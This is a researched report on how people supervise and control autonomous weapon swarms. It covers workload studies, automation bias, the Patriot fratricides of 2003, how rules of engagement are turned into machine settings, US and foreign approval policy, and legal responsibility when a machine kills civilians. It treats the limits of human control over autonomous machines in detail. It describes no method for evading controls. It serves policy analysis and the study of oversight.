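Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' workload with sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. Software used these readings to estimate workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were above the threshold for overload.

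The commanders seem to have coped well most of the time, but the worst moments had little to do with how many robots were moving. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, while the team was trying to restart its system with 30 simulated robots and the communications network kept failing. The day before, visitors had come to watch, and the commander hurried to free robots that were blocking one another. Overload made up 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes of that shift and less than 5% in the rest of it.

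The workload figures are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model, although looking at the display was probably a large part of the job. They had trained their software on people supervising a single simulated aircraft. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it every week, so the results are weak evidence of how a newly trained soldier would cope.

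### How many robots were really active

The figure of 100 robots includes simulated ones. On the visitors' day, the team placed 91 physical robots in the launch area and used 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. It later added 30 simulated robots, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles in all. They were not all active at once, because drone batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and simulated enemies disabled many robots early on. In its largest run, the team set out 140 physical robots and later added 50 simulated ones, but two commanders shared the work and deployed 110 in all.

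Crowding was one reason robots stood idle. Brown and Adams report that satellite positioning could be wrong by up to 5 metres, so the team kept the robots 5 metres apart in the launch area. Drones whose path was blocked drained their batteries by hovering while they looked for another route. The team had hoped to bring 250 physical robots but ended up with 183.

The other team, from the defence company Northrop Grumman, reported a larger number. Taranta and colleagues write that one user controlled 174 robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. But that user worked with a commander who set objectives, an engineer who watched for faults, an officer who ran field operations, a network specialist and eight or nine support staff. Including the user, that makes 13 or 14 people, or about 13 robots per person.

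Many of the helpers handled safety and logistics, and Taranta and colleagues expect that fewer will be needed as the technology matures. The division between commander and operator may be harder to remove, because the team settled on its roles partly by finding out how much responsibility one person could take on without becoming overloaded.

### What the commanders could see

The commanders directed their robots mainly through icons on a three-dimensional map. Adams and colleagues had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, capacity was limited and robots often lost contact. Inside buildings, the robots had no connection.

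The map could also be badly out of date. One commander recalled that position reports once arrived at least half a minute late and the team kept sending orders anyway. "We were flying blind," the commander said. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 300 metres in half a minute, about the width of the training site.

Even so, the commanders had an easier job than a supervisor in battle would have. The robots' cameras could read the printed codes easily, so an icon was usually right if the robot had seen the code properly. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more recognition errors might increase the supervisor's workload. In a real fight, the supervisor would have to judge whether an icon marked "hostile robot" was actually a crewed vehicle or a friendly machine. OFFSET is good evidence that an expert can direct a large swarm, but almost no evidence that one person can check the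 swarm's targets.

### Newer experiments

The number of machines under a supervisor's control can change suddenly in battle, as some are lost and others arrive. Hunt and colleagues tested how this affects people by showing 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. In each clip one drone vanished, and the volunteers had to name its colour and rate how hard they were working.

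Adding or removing two drones between clips had little effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell when the number rose by eight or more and improved when it dropped by that much. After a small decrease, people tended to report a higher workload than when the number had stayed the same, as if some of the earlier effort carried over.

This suggests sending a supervisor reinforcements a few at a time may be safer than sending them all at once. But the volunteers only had to watch for a missing dot, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most such monitoring. They expect real operators to spend more time giving orders and dealing with unfamiliar problems.

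*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) tested a system that uses a language model to help people direct groups of robots. Unexpected problems caused the most stress here too. Operators' heart rate and skin response rose when something they needed was missing and they had to send robots to find an alternative, but stayed fairly stable when the robots could carry out a task immediately. As in OFFSET, a supervisor's workload depended heavily on how often the plan failed, and an enemy will try to make it fail as often as possible.

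### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. A supervisor may miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in 1999 with students performing a simulated flying task. Students without a computer aid noticed 97% of the events they were supposed to catch. Those with an aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to point out. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their accurate instruments contradicted it. Trained supervisors might do better, but they would often have no accurate instruments to check the machine's advice against.

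People's attention also drifts when nothing happens for hours, and they need time to understand the situation when they suddenly have to act. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), a review of earlier research, concludes that people can perform worse when their workload is either very low or very high. A supervisor in a machine battle could go from one extreme to the other in seconds.

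Trusting the software can also be a reasonable choice. If it identifies 98% of targets correctly, a supervisor who approves all of 1,000 targets will be right 980 times. A more sceptical supervisor might catch half of the 20 errors but also wrongly reject 5% of the correct targets. That would prevent 10 wrong attacks but let 49 enemy machines go. A commander may well prefer the supervisor who approves everything if the wrong targets are cheap friendly drones, though scepticism is worth much more if some of them have people aboard.

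### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-known combat example of these problems is Patriot, an American ground-based air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its crews were with their batteries, so they did not need a long radio link to stop a launch. But like remote supervisors, they saw their targets only as symbols on a screen.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the symbol on the battery's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The Tornado did not reply to the system's friend-or-foe query, probably because of a power failure in its equipment. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide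 and fired in self-defence.

Lack of time explains only part of the mistake, because this crew had only one target to judge and a minute is almost as long as the launch window against the slow drones in the earlier example. The board found that the software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq might have. The crew's training had concentrated on general threats and not taught them to spot false alarms.

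The crew also had a poor picture of the air traffic around them, because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board thought a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, so waiting would have seemed very dangerous.

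On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter near Karbala, killing its pilot. The system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, reports in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. On his account, nobody decided to attack the F/A-18, whereas the Tornado was attacked because people made a wrong decision.

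The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in a 2005 report that Patriot worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the main fighting, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so false alarms were a serious danger. The panel called for more operator involvement, with changes to the software, displays and training.

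### Can better displays, training and alerts restore control?

Displays can make mistakes much easier to notice if they include information that the classification software did not use. A second radar, a flight plan or a message from a neighbouring unit might have helped the Patriot crew more than a clearer symbol. A display can also show how old its information is, but this does not guarantee caution, since the OFFSET commanders continued to give orders even though they knew their map was out of date.

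Training can help too, especially if it includes convincing false alarms. A crew that has practised only with genuine threats has little reason to doubt the next alarm. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are poor at monitoring an automatic system and stepping in when it fails. He wanted crews to become expert at judging the system's output, which takes far longer than learning to follow a drill.

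Alerts by exception save time by having software handle routine targets and refer only doubtful ones to the supervisor. If it referred three of the 20 slow drones, checking them would take the supervisor 30 of the 57.5 seconds available before launch. But software can misidentify a target without flagging it as doubtful. The Tornado met the system's criteria for a missile, so an alert for uncertain targets might never have appeared. More sensitive alerts would also refer more targets that the software had identified correctly, and the supervisor would soon run out of time again.

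Some researchers want to measure when a supervisor is overloaded and have software take over part of the work. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) tested ways of predicting workload from sensors worn by 64 people, each during 52.5 minutes of simulated supervisory tasks of changing difficulty. Adams and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory experiment in which a system that adjusted its autonomy to the operator's workload improved overall performance. Such a system could work well for navigation or fault reports. But if it also took over target approvals, humans would check targets least often during the heaviest fighting.

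These aids are most promising for ground robots and boats, because the supervisor often has minutes to study a target. With that much time, a supervisor who has an independent source of information, good training and only a few doubtful cases could have real control over individual attacks. Against 20 jet-powered drones, the supervisor would mainly control whether the automatic defence was switched on, as a Phalanx crew does.

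## How commanders set limits and delegate authority

During a mass attack by fast drones, a supervisor has almost no time to judge individual targets, so people control the defending machines mainly through decisions made before the fight. Rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when, where and against what soldiers may use force. Soldiers can interpret these orders, but commanders must translate them into maps, times, lists and numbers for an autonomous machine.

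### From an order to machine settings

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 limits attacks to the time and area that commanders intend, but it does not specify which settings a machine must have or who may change them. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, contains five draft procedures for units that use AI in targeting, because formal doctrine has yet to provide them.

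An order would probably need at least five kinds of setting. The area is a shape on a digital map, with a maximum height for aircraft. The period has a start and an end on the machine's clock. The permitted target types are classes that the software can recognise, each with a minimum probability. The order also needs a maximum number of attacks and a list of conditions that stop an attack. The machine may attack only if all the limits are met and no stop condition applies.

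Programmers can easily turn areas and times into settings, but not words such as "threatening". If a commander orders robots to attack any uncrewed boat that threatens a beach, a programmer has to replace "threatens" with something sensors can measure, perhaps a speed above 15 knots and a course towards the shore. A fisherman hurrying home before a storm would meet both conditions.

A limit on the number of attacks is crude but useful, because it caps the number of wrong attacks even when everyone has misjudged the software. If planners expect 2% of target choices to be wrong and the true figure is 50%, a machine limited to three attacks can still make at most three wrong ones. Machines that may lose contact with each other can't safely share one limit, so the commander has to divide it among them in advance. Some may then run out of permitted attacks while others have several left.

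A sensible rule lets a supervisor tighten any limit immediately but allows only a more senior person to loosen one. Loosening a limit by mistake may kill somebody, which is worse than letting an enemy machine through because a limit was too tight.

### Illustration: a coastal strip for six hours

In an invented example, a brigade commander sends 12 interceptor drones, four armed UGVs and three armed USVs to hold 5 kilometres of coast from 06:00 to 12:00. They operate under supervised autonomy, with one supervisor 30 kilometres away.

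| Setting | Value | Who may loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | From 1 km inland to 4 km out to sea | Brigade commander |
| Time | 06:00 to 12:00 | Brigade commander |
| Target types | Uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats, each with a probability of at least 80% | Theatre commander |
| Attacks | 36: one per interceptor, three per UGV, four per USV | Brigade commander |
| Conditions for stopping | A halt order, a person detected near the target, or two minutes without contact | Theatre commander |
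| Restart after a halt | Only after checking the reason for the halt | Brigade commander |

At 06:40 five enemy drones arrive. The software launches seven interceptors, which destroy all five before the supervisor has examined more than one. At 08:10 an enemy UGV drives slowly along the beach road. The supervisor has several minutes to look at it, agrees that it is uncrewed and lets the attack go ahead.

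At 09:25 two explosive USVs enter the area at 40 knots, just over three minutes from the beach. One defending USV sinks the leading boat. Then a small open boat appears, the third so far, heading for the shore at 20 knots. The software classifies it as uncrewed with a probability of 81%, and a defending USV turns towards it at 30 knots.

The USV is 1,800 metres from the other boat and will open fire at 500 metres. The two are closing at about 26 metres per second, which leaves 50 seconds. The USV's camera sits too low to show anything but a hull and spray, so the condition about detecting a person has no effect. An aerial drone's picture shows two people aboard the other boat. The supervisor needs 35 seconds to receive the picture, notice the people and halt all attacks at sea, so the order arrives with about 15 seconds to spare.

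The halt saves the fishermen, but it also protects the remaining explosive boat, which is 2 kilometres from the beach and will arrive in 97 seconds. The supervisor asks the brigade commander for permission to restart, but the answer takes four minutes. By then the boat has blown up beside an unmanned ground vehicle and destroyed it.

Afterwards, reviewers compare the recorded pictures, the software's probabilities, the settings and the times of all orders. They find that the supervisor acted correctly. The commander had written the order the evening before, and a nearby fishing harbour had reopened that morning. The reviewers recommend requiring an aerial picture before any attack on a boat. They also want a control that protects one chosen object without halting everything else, because the supervisor had too little time to search through menus.

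Such a review depends on complete records from the machines. If a USV sinks with the only copy of its pictures, nobody may be able to tell why it turned towards a particular boat.

### Who decides what, and when

Authority in most armed forces passes down through several levels, and the people at each level know different things when they decide. In simplified form:

| Level | Main decisions | What these people know when they decide |
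|---|---|---|
| Political leaders | Whether to fight, and which attacks need their approval | The aims and risks of the war |
| Defence ministry | Whether a weapon may enter service | Test results |
| Theatre commander | Rules of engagement and permitted target types | The enemy's forces and civilian life in the region |
| Brigade commander | Area, hours and number of attacks | The local ground and recent reconnaissance |
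| Supervisor | Halting, redirecting and tightening limits | What the machines report during the fight |

In a remotely controlled attack, the person who fires can take all the latest information into account. With autonomous machines, people higher up make much of the decision hours or years earlier. They can weigh the general risk of meeting a fishing boat, but they can't know about the particular boat a machine encounters.

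Armies already delegate a great deal of authority to junior officers, and many teach them to follow a commander's purpose when the plan no longer fits. A lieutenant who found a reopened harbour inside the assigned area would probably stop and call headquarters, but a machine would do so only if someone had thought to make a harbour full of boats a condition for stopping.

Orders that expire sooner recover some of what early delegation loses. Suppose civilian boats enter the strip at random, on average once every ten hours. If the commander doesn't check the strip for six hours, there is a 45% chance that at least one boat has entered in that time. If the order expires every hour unless the commander checks again and renews it, that chance is about 10% at each renewal. But each renewal requires a working link and time for the commander to look, and the robots stop fighting if it doesn't arrive.

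In *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn’t ready for it*, David Petraeus, a retired American general, and Isaac Flanagan predict that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". They expect autonomous machines to form units as large as battalions that coordinate without human intervention. Their forecast is much more convincing for defence against fast drones than for fights between slow ground robots or boats.

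### The American approval procedure

The United States has the most detailed public procedure for approving autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires approval from three senior officials before a weapon enters formal development and again before it is fielded. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

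Before development, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended limits and accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target. They also want a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for results from realistic tests that include enemy countermeasures. The tests must also show that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. The officials also look for trained operators with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

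Approval covers a particular use, so a weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside it. An American commander in the coastal example might therefore be unable to add crewed boats to the target list, even with the theatre commander's agreement.

Supervised weapons are exempt from the senior review only for certain uses, such as striking equipment to defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks. Another exemption covers defending uncrewed vehicles, but it would probably not apply to the coastal robots, since their mission is to hold ground. However, a commander could get around this limit by placing robots wherever he wanted to stop the enemy and describing every attack as defending the robots.

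Outsiders can't judge how strict the procedure is in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Four years later, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Congress has since legislated on the notification of waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*), which may at least show lawmakers how often the Pentagon waives the review.

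### New targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, which describes how the American armed forces choose what to attack. The Pentagon did not announce or publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy in June. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

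The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing within their area. But doctrine influences what officers learn and which weapons the services request, so the chapter makes supervised autonomy more likely.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This statement describes current practice, so it doesn't contradict a chapter about the future. It is hard to test because it doesn't define "AI" or "critical". Phalanx can select and fire at targets automatically, so the claim can be true only if the Pentagon doesn't count Phalanx's software as AI.

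Before Directive 3000.09 was revised in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the policy did not require a human in the loop and never used the phrase. A defence official therefore misdescribed the directive in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* by claiming that it has always kept a human operator in the loop. The 2023 text requires human judgement, which a commander may be able to exercise by setting limits hours before an attack.

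### Has the Pentagon updated its autonomy policy?

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered the update of the directive and requires a review every year. CSIS notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says the update should ensure that the military adopts AI in ways that respect the chain of command.

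Just Security treated the update as still pending on 24 July, and no new text seems to have become public since the September deadline. The January 2023 version is therefore the latest public one, though it may no longer be in force. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new rules may stay secret.

The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can, without federal knowledge and approval, disable or materially modify an AI system that soldiers depend on. This is sensible for a battle between machines, since a supplier that could switch off a whole fleet would be a serious weakness. But it also limits a supplier's power to enforce its own restrictions. The Pentagon had already taken coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic in early 2026, after the company refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons,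 according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Responsibility stays with commanders and agency heads. Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that the memorandum relies on the military chain of command for accountability instead of outside regulators. Senator Gallego worries that a hastily fielded weapon could fail abroad. He argues that a friendly-fire incident could lead a host country to withdraw American access to its bases, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by manipulating the weapon.

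The Pentagon is also speeding up approvals for weapons used against drones. In a memo signed on 28 September, Secretary Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon, and set a ten-day target for legal reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo does not change the rules on using these weapons in operations. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Counting delay as a risk is reasonable when drones are already attacking a base, but ten days may be too short to understand how new software chooses its targets.

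### Autonomous Warfare Command

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo from Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command that Hegseth announced in September. The command now has a timetable and an approved mission, which is to work with industry and the armed forces to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems "while winning the cost exchange".

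| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces, including on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress about the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

The Autonomous Warfare Command would join 11 existing combatant commands (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). Each armed service would set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

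The legal basis for the new combatant command is unsettled. Vincent writes that creating one requires authorisation by law. The National Law Review argues that the president can do so under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, although the Senate would have to confirm the four-star commander. President Trump re-established Space Command in 2019, which supports the second view. The legal basis for the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants is more doubtful, and they may need legislation. According to the November memo, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

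The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line but weaker purchasing powers. This provision is only in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to the National Law Review.

Despite its name, the new command may have little control over individual attacks, since its published mission is mostly to build and supply machines. Project Agincourt's leaders want regional commanders to choose their own mix of systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, and those commanders would presumably still set the rules of engagement. But the new command could influence how much control they have, because it will help decide which machines to buy and therefore which settings are available.

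### Ukraine, Russia, China and the United Kingdom

Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, but many brigades also run their own drone and robot units. The person who approves an attack is therefore often close to the fighting and may be the pilot. This arrangement suits remote control and lets units adapt quickly. It would work less well for supervised autonomy if neighbouring brigades set different limits on their machines and did not tell each other what those limits were. Ukraine does not seem to have a public equivalent of Directive 3000.09.

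Russia created a similar branch in 2025. In working papers for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it has argued that a human operator or a higher-level control system should be able to change a weapon's mode or switch it off. The wording doesn't specify whether that higher-level system must include a person. Russia also wants each state to decide for itself what form human control takes. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone could search for and select targets by itself. That is an enemy's assessment, and it doesn't show what limits Russian crews set before launch.

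China told the same talks in 2022 that acceptable autonomous weapons must remain under human control and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. Read literally, this would exclude a machine that keeps attacking after it loses contact. But such a machine would probably not be covered by the ban China proposed, which applies only to weapons that combine several extreme features, including being impossible to stop and learning beyond what people expect. Chinese commanders share authority with political officers, which might make it harder to delegate decisions to a supervisor. How this would work in a battle between machines is not publicly known.

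Britain's approach is closest to the American one. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision or control through limits that people set beforehand. The ministry considers constant supervision an unnecessary constraint in some cases, such as defending a ship against missiles too fast for a person to react to. Under that policy, the area, time and target settings could count as the human involvement even if nobody watched the attack.

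## Law and accountability when a machine makes a mistake

The people who set a machine's limits and watch it fight have the legal duties for its attacks, because a machine can have none. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, has no general rule that a person must approve each attack, but it does require people to keep every attack within the law. Many of its targeting rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Turkey have not joined the protocol, though the United States accepts many of its rules as binding custom.

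### Why destroying an enemy robot is usually lawful

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. Under the protocol, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage at the time. An enemy UGV that is armed or taking ammunition to the front easily meets both conditions. If nobody is near it, the attack harms no one, and the attacker has no duty to capture the robot instead.

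A machine with nobody aboard can still be a civilian object, such as a farmer's driverless tractor or a drone carrying blood samples. An order to attack every uncrewed vehicle in an area would cover these too.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Enemy military robots don't count as civilian losses, however many the attacker destroys. But destroying one cheap robot often brings little military advantage, so it justifies little harm to civilians. Blowing up a supply robot beside an occupied house would be harder to defend than blowing up a tank there. The law has no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and commanders are judged by what they could reasonably expect when they decided.

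The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, to choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. What is feasible depends on the time available, so attackers must do more to verify a slow UGV than a jet-powered drone.

The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains that verification concerns the particular object. Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but knowing this doesn't establish whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van. An order to attack any enemy UGV in a valley therefore leaves most of the verification to be done. The law does not forbid people to rely on instruments for this, as air-defence crews have done with radar for decades, but they need good grounds to trust the instrument in the place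 where they use it.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction limits when, where and how armies may use autonomous weapons, but can't support a blanket ban on existing ones. The argument is convincing for an empty valley or the open sea, but it gives a commander less freedom on a road that farmers use.

### The wounded, surrender and false white flags

Ground robots in Ukraine carry supplies forward and sometimes bring wounded soldiers back. The law protects vehicles that an army assigns exclusively to medical transport, and it protects wounded soldiers who have stopped fighting. The same robot could therefore be a lawful target on its way to the front and carry a protected person on its way back. Its closed capsule may look identical on camera both times. An attacker who couldn't have known about the patient has probably committed no crime, but one who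 has watched robots evacuate casualties along that route all week has good reason to check for wounded soldiers before striking.

People can also surrender to a machine. When the two Russian soldiers near Kharkiv held up their cardboard sign in 2025, a remote operator could read it. An autonomous robot that looks only for enemy machines might ignore the soldiers and keep firing at a robot beside them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) mentions wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians.

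A robot can't surrender in the legal sense, but its operators could put a white flag on it as a trick. Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to surrender. Using the trick only to destroy another robot would not break this rule, although a separate rule against misusing the flag of truce could still apply. The trick would be dangerous even if it harmed nobody at first, because armies might then program their machines to ignore white flags.

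### Why supervisors are lawful targets

A soldier who supervises robots is a combatant, so the enemy may attack at any time, even when the soldier is off duty, unless the soldier is wounded, sick, captured or surrendering. Distance makes no difference under humanitarian law, so a supervisor in a basement 60 kilometres from the front is as lawful a target as an infantryman in a trench. An attack on a supervisor in a neutral country would raise further legal questions.

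Civilian contractors lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, which would include supervising robots' attacks. An engineer who wrote the software at a company months earlier would usually keep that protection.

The control room is a military objective because of how it is used, even if it is a rented flat. The neighbours remain civilians, so an attacker has to consider the expected harm to them. The supervisor's own side must, as far as feasible, keep control rooms out of densely populated areas. Killing one supervisor might disable dozens of machines, so an attacker could claim a larger military advantage from it than from destroying a single robot, and use that to justify greater risk to the neighbours.

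### A truck mistaken for a robot

In an invented case, a brigade sends 40 armed UGVs into a valley under supervised autonomy, with one supervisor 30 kilometres away. The robots may attack anything their software classifies as an enemy UGV with a probability of at least 80%. They report each target and fire after 20 seconds unless the supervisor objects.

A farmer drives a low truck along the valley road, with nets hung over it, including the cab, to protect it from drones. The software gives an 86% probability that the truck is an enemy unmanned ground vehicle. In the same 20 seconds, other robots report five more targets. The supervisor needs 10 seconds to check a picture, so he can check only two of the six. Nothing on the screen gives him a reason to start with the truck, so he has a one-in-three chance of checking it. He checks two others, and the robot fires and kills the farmer.

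Investigators later find that the software mistook 8% of small trucks for UGVs in tests. The developer had reported this, and the official who approved the software allowed its use only in areas without civilian traffic. The commander knew about this condition and believed the road was closed. But the district office had let farmers use the road for the harvest, and its message had reached only a clerk at brigade headquarters.

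| Who | What they knew | What they controlled | Most plausible responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Six targets were due for attack within 20 seconds | A veto, and a halt order for all the robots | Little or none |
| Commander | The error rate and the condition, but not the permits | The area, the 20-second limit and the number of robots per supervisor | Disciplinary, for poor precautions |
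| Developer | The error rate, but not the place of use | The software and the warnings about it | Little, because it gave a warning |
| Approving official | The test results | The conditions of use | Little, because the condition was sensible |
| State | The permits, through its headquarters | Staffing, procedures and compensation | Legal responsibility for the attack |

The commander's weakest decision was to set the 20-second limit. A vehicle travelling at 20 kilometres per hour covers about 330 metres in a minute, during which the supervisor could have checked all six pictures. The brigade would usually have lost little by waiting, so the limit is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets.

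### Testing each form of responsibility

Criminal responsibility is hard to establish when nobody meant to kill a civilian. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. If a robot hits a civilian truck that its supervisor never saw, the supervisor had neither that intention nor that knowledge.

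The commander would face greater legal risk if he had known about the harvest. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case that wilful attacks on civilians can include reckless ones, though not merely negligent ones. If 50 small trucks passed the robots each day, an 8% error rate would mean they misidentified about four a day. A commander who knew this and sent the robots anyway would be accepting several civilian deaths. In this case, he failed to check an outdated report, which looks like negligence. National military law might punish that failure as a breach of duty.

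Command responsibility makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not fit the truck case, because a robot can't commit a crime and the supervisor probably didn't commit one either. The commander has to answer for his own decisions instead.

The farmer's family might sue the developer over a defective product. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* shields military contractors from such claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Having reported the 8% error rate would greatly help the developer. If it had hidden the test results, it would lose this defence, but the family's claim could still fail. In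 *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed claims over an Iranian airliner that a US warship had shot down, killing all 290 people aboard. The court held that American law barred claims arising from combat, including those against companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system.

The approving official would be at fault if he had known the error rate and still allowed the software on busy roads. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether the law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances, and national approval procedures can add further conditions. The official did roughly what such reviews are for when he restricted the software to areas without civilian traffic. He might still have asked how a commander would know whether an area was free of it.

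The state is the easiest party to hold legally responsible because, under the protocol, it answers for everything its armed forces do. The family need not identify a guilty individual. The attack must still have broken the law, and lawyers disagree about whether an attack made through an honest and reasonable mistake does so. But headquarters had the message about the harvest, and an army's poor internal communication is a weak excuse for its mistakes.

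Victims and their families may find it very hard to collect compensation. Foreign courts often refuse to hear claims against a state, and governments tend to pay voluntarily, if at all. In 1996, eight years after a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians killed, without accepting legal liability.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

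A responsibility gap occurs when a machine does harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and that the makers and users of a machine that keeps learning may be unable to foresee or control what it does.

Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considers whether the programmer, the commander or the machine could be held responsible for a mistake. He argues that a programmer who disclosed that the machine might attack the wrong targets is not to blame when it does. A commander can't fairly be blamed for choices the machine made by itself, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Since Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the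 deaths in it, he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

These arguments only partly fit the truck case. The software did not change after testing, and its makers knew roughly how often it mistook trucks for UGVs. Everyone who read the test report could foresee that it might kill somebody like the farmer, even if nobody could foresee that it would kill him in particular. Matthias's argument is much stronger for a weapon that keeps learning during the battle, because its tested error rate may no longer apply.

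In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects Sparrow's conclusion about commanders, arguing that they can have enough control over whether a weapon causes harm even if they don't choose its targets. The commander in the truck case could have shortened the list of permitted targets, lengthened the veto period or decided not to deploy the robots. He is responsible for taking the risk, as he would be if he had fired artillery at a place he had not checked.

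Some deaths may be nobody's fault. If the farmer had ignored a properly guarded roadblock and the supervisor had had plenty of time, everyone might have acted reasonably. Such cases also happen without autonomy. In August 2021, an American crew watched a car in Kabul for about eight hours, then destroyed it with a remotely controlled drone, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon punished nobody. Autonomy may make such cases more common and leave investigators without a person who can explain why the target looked hostile.

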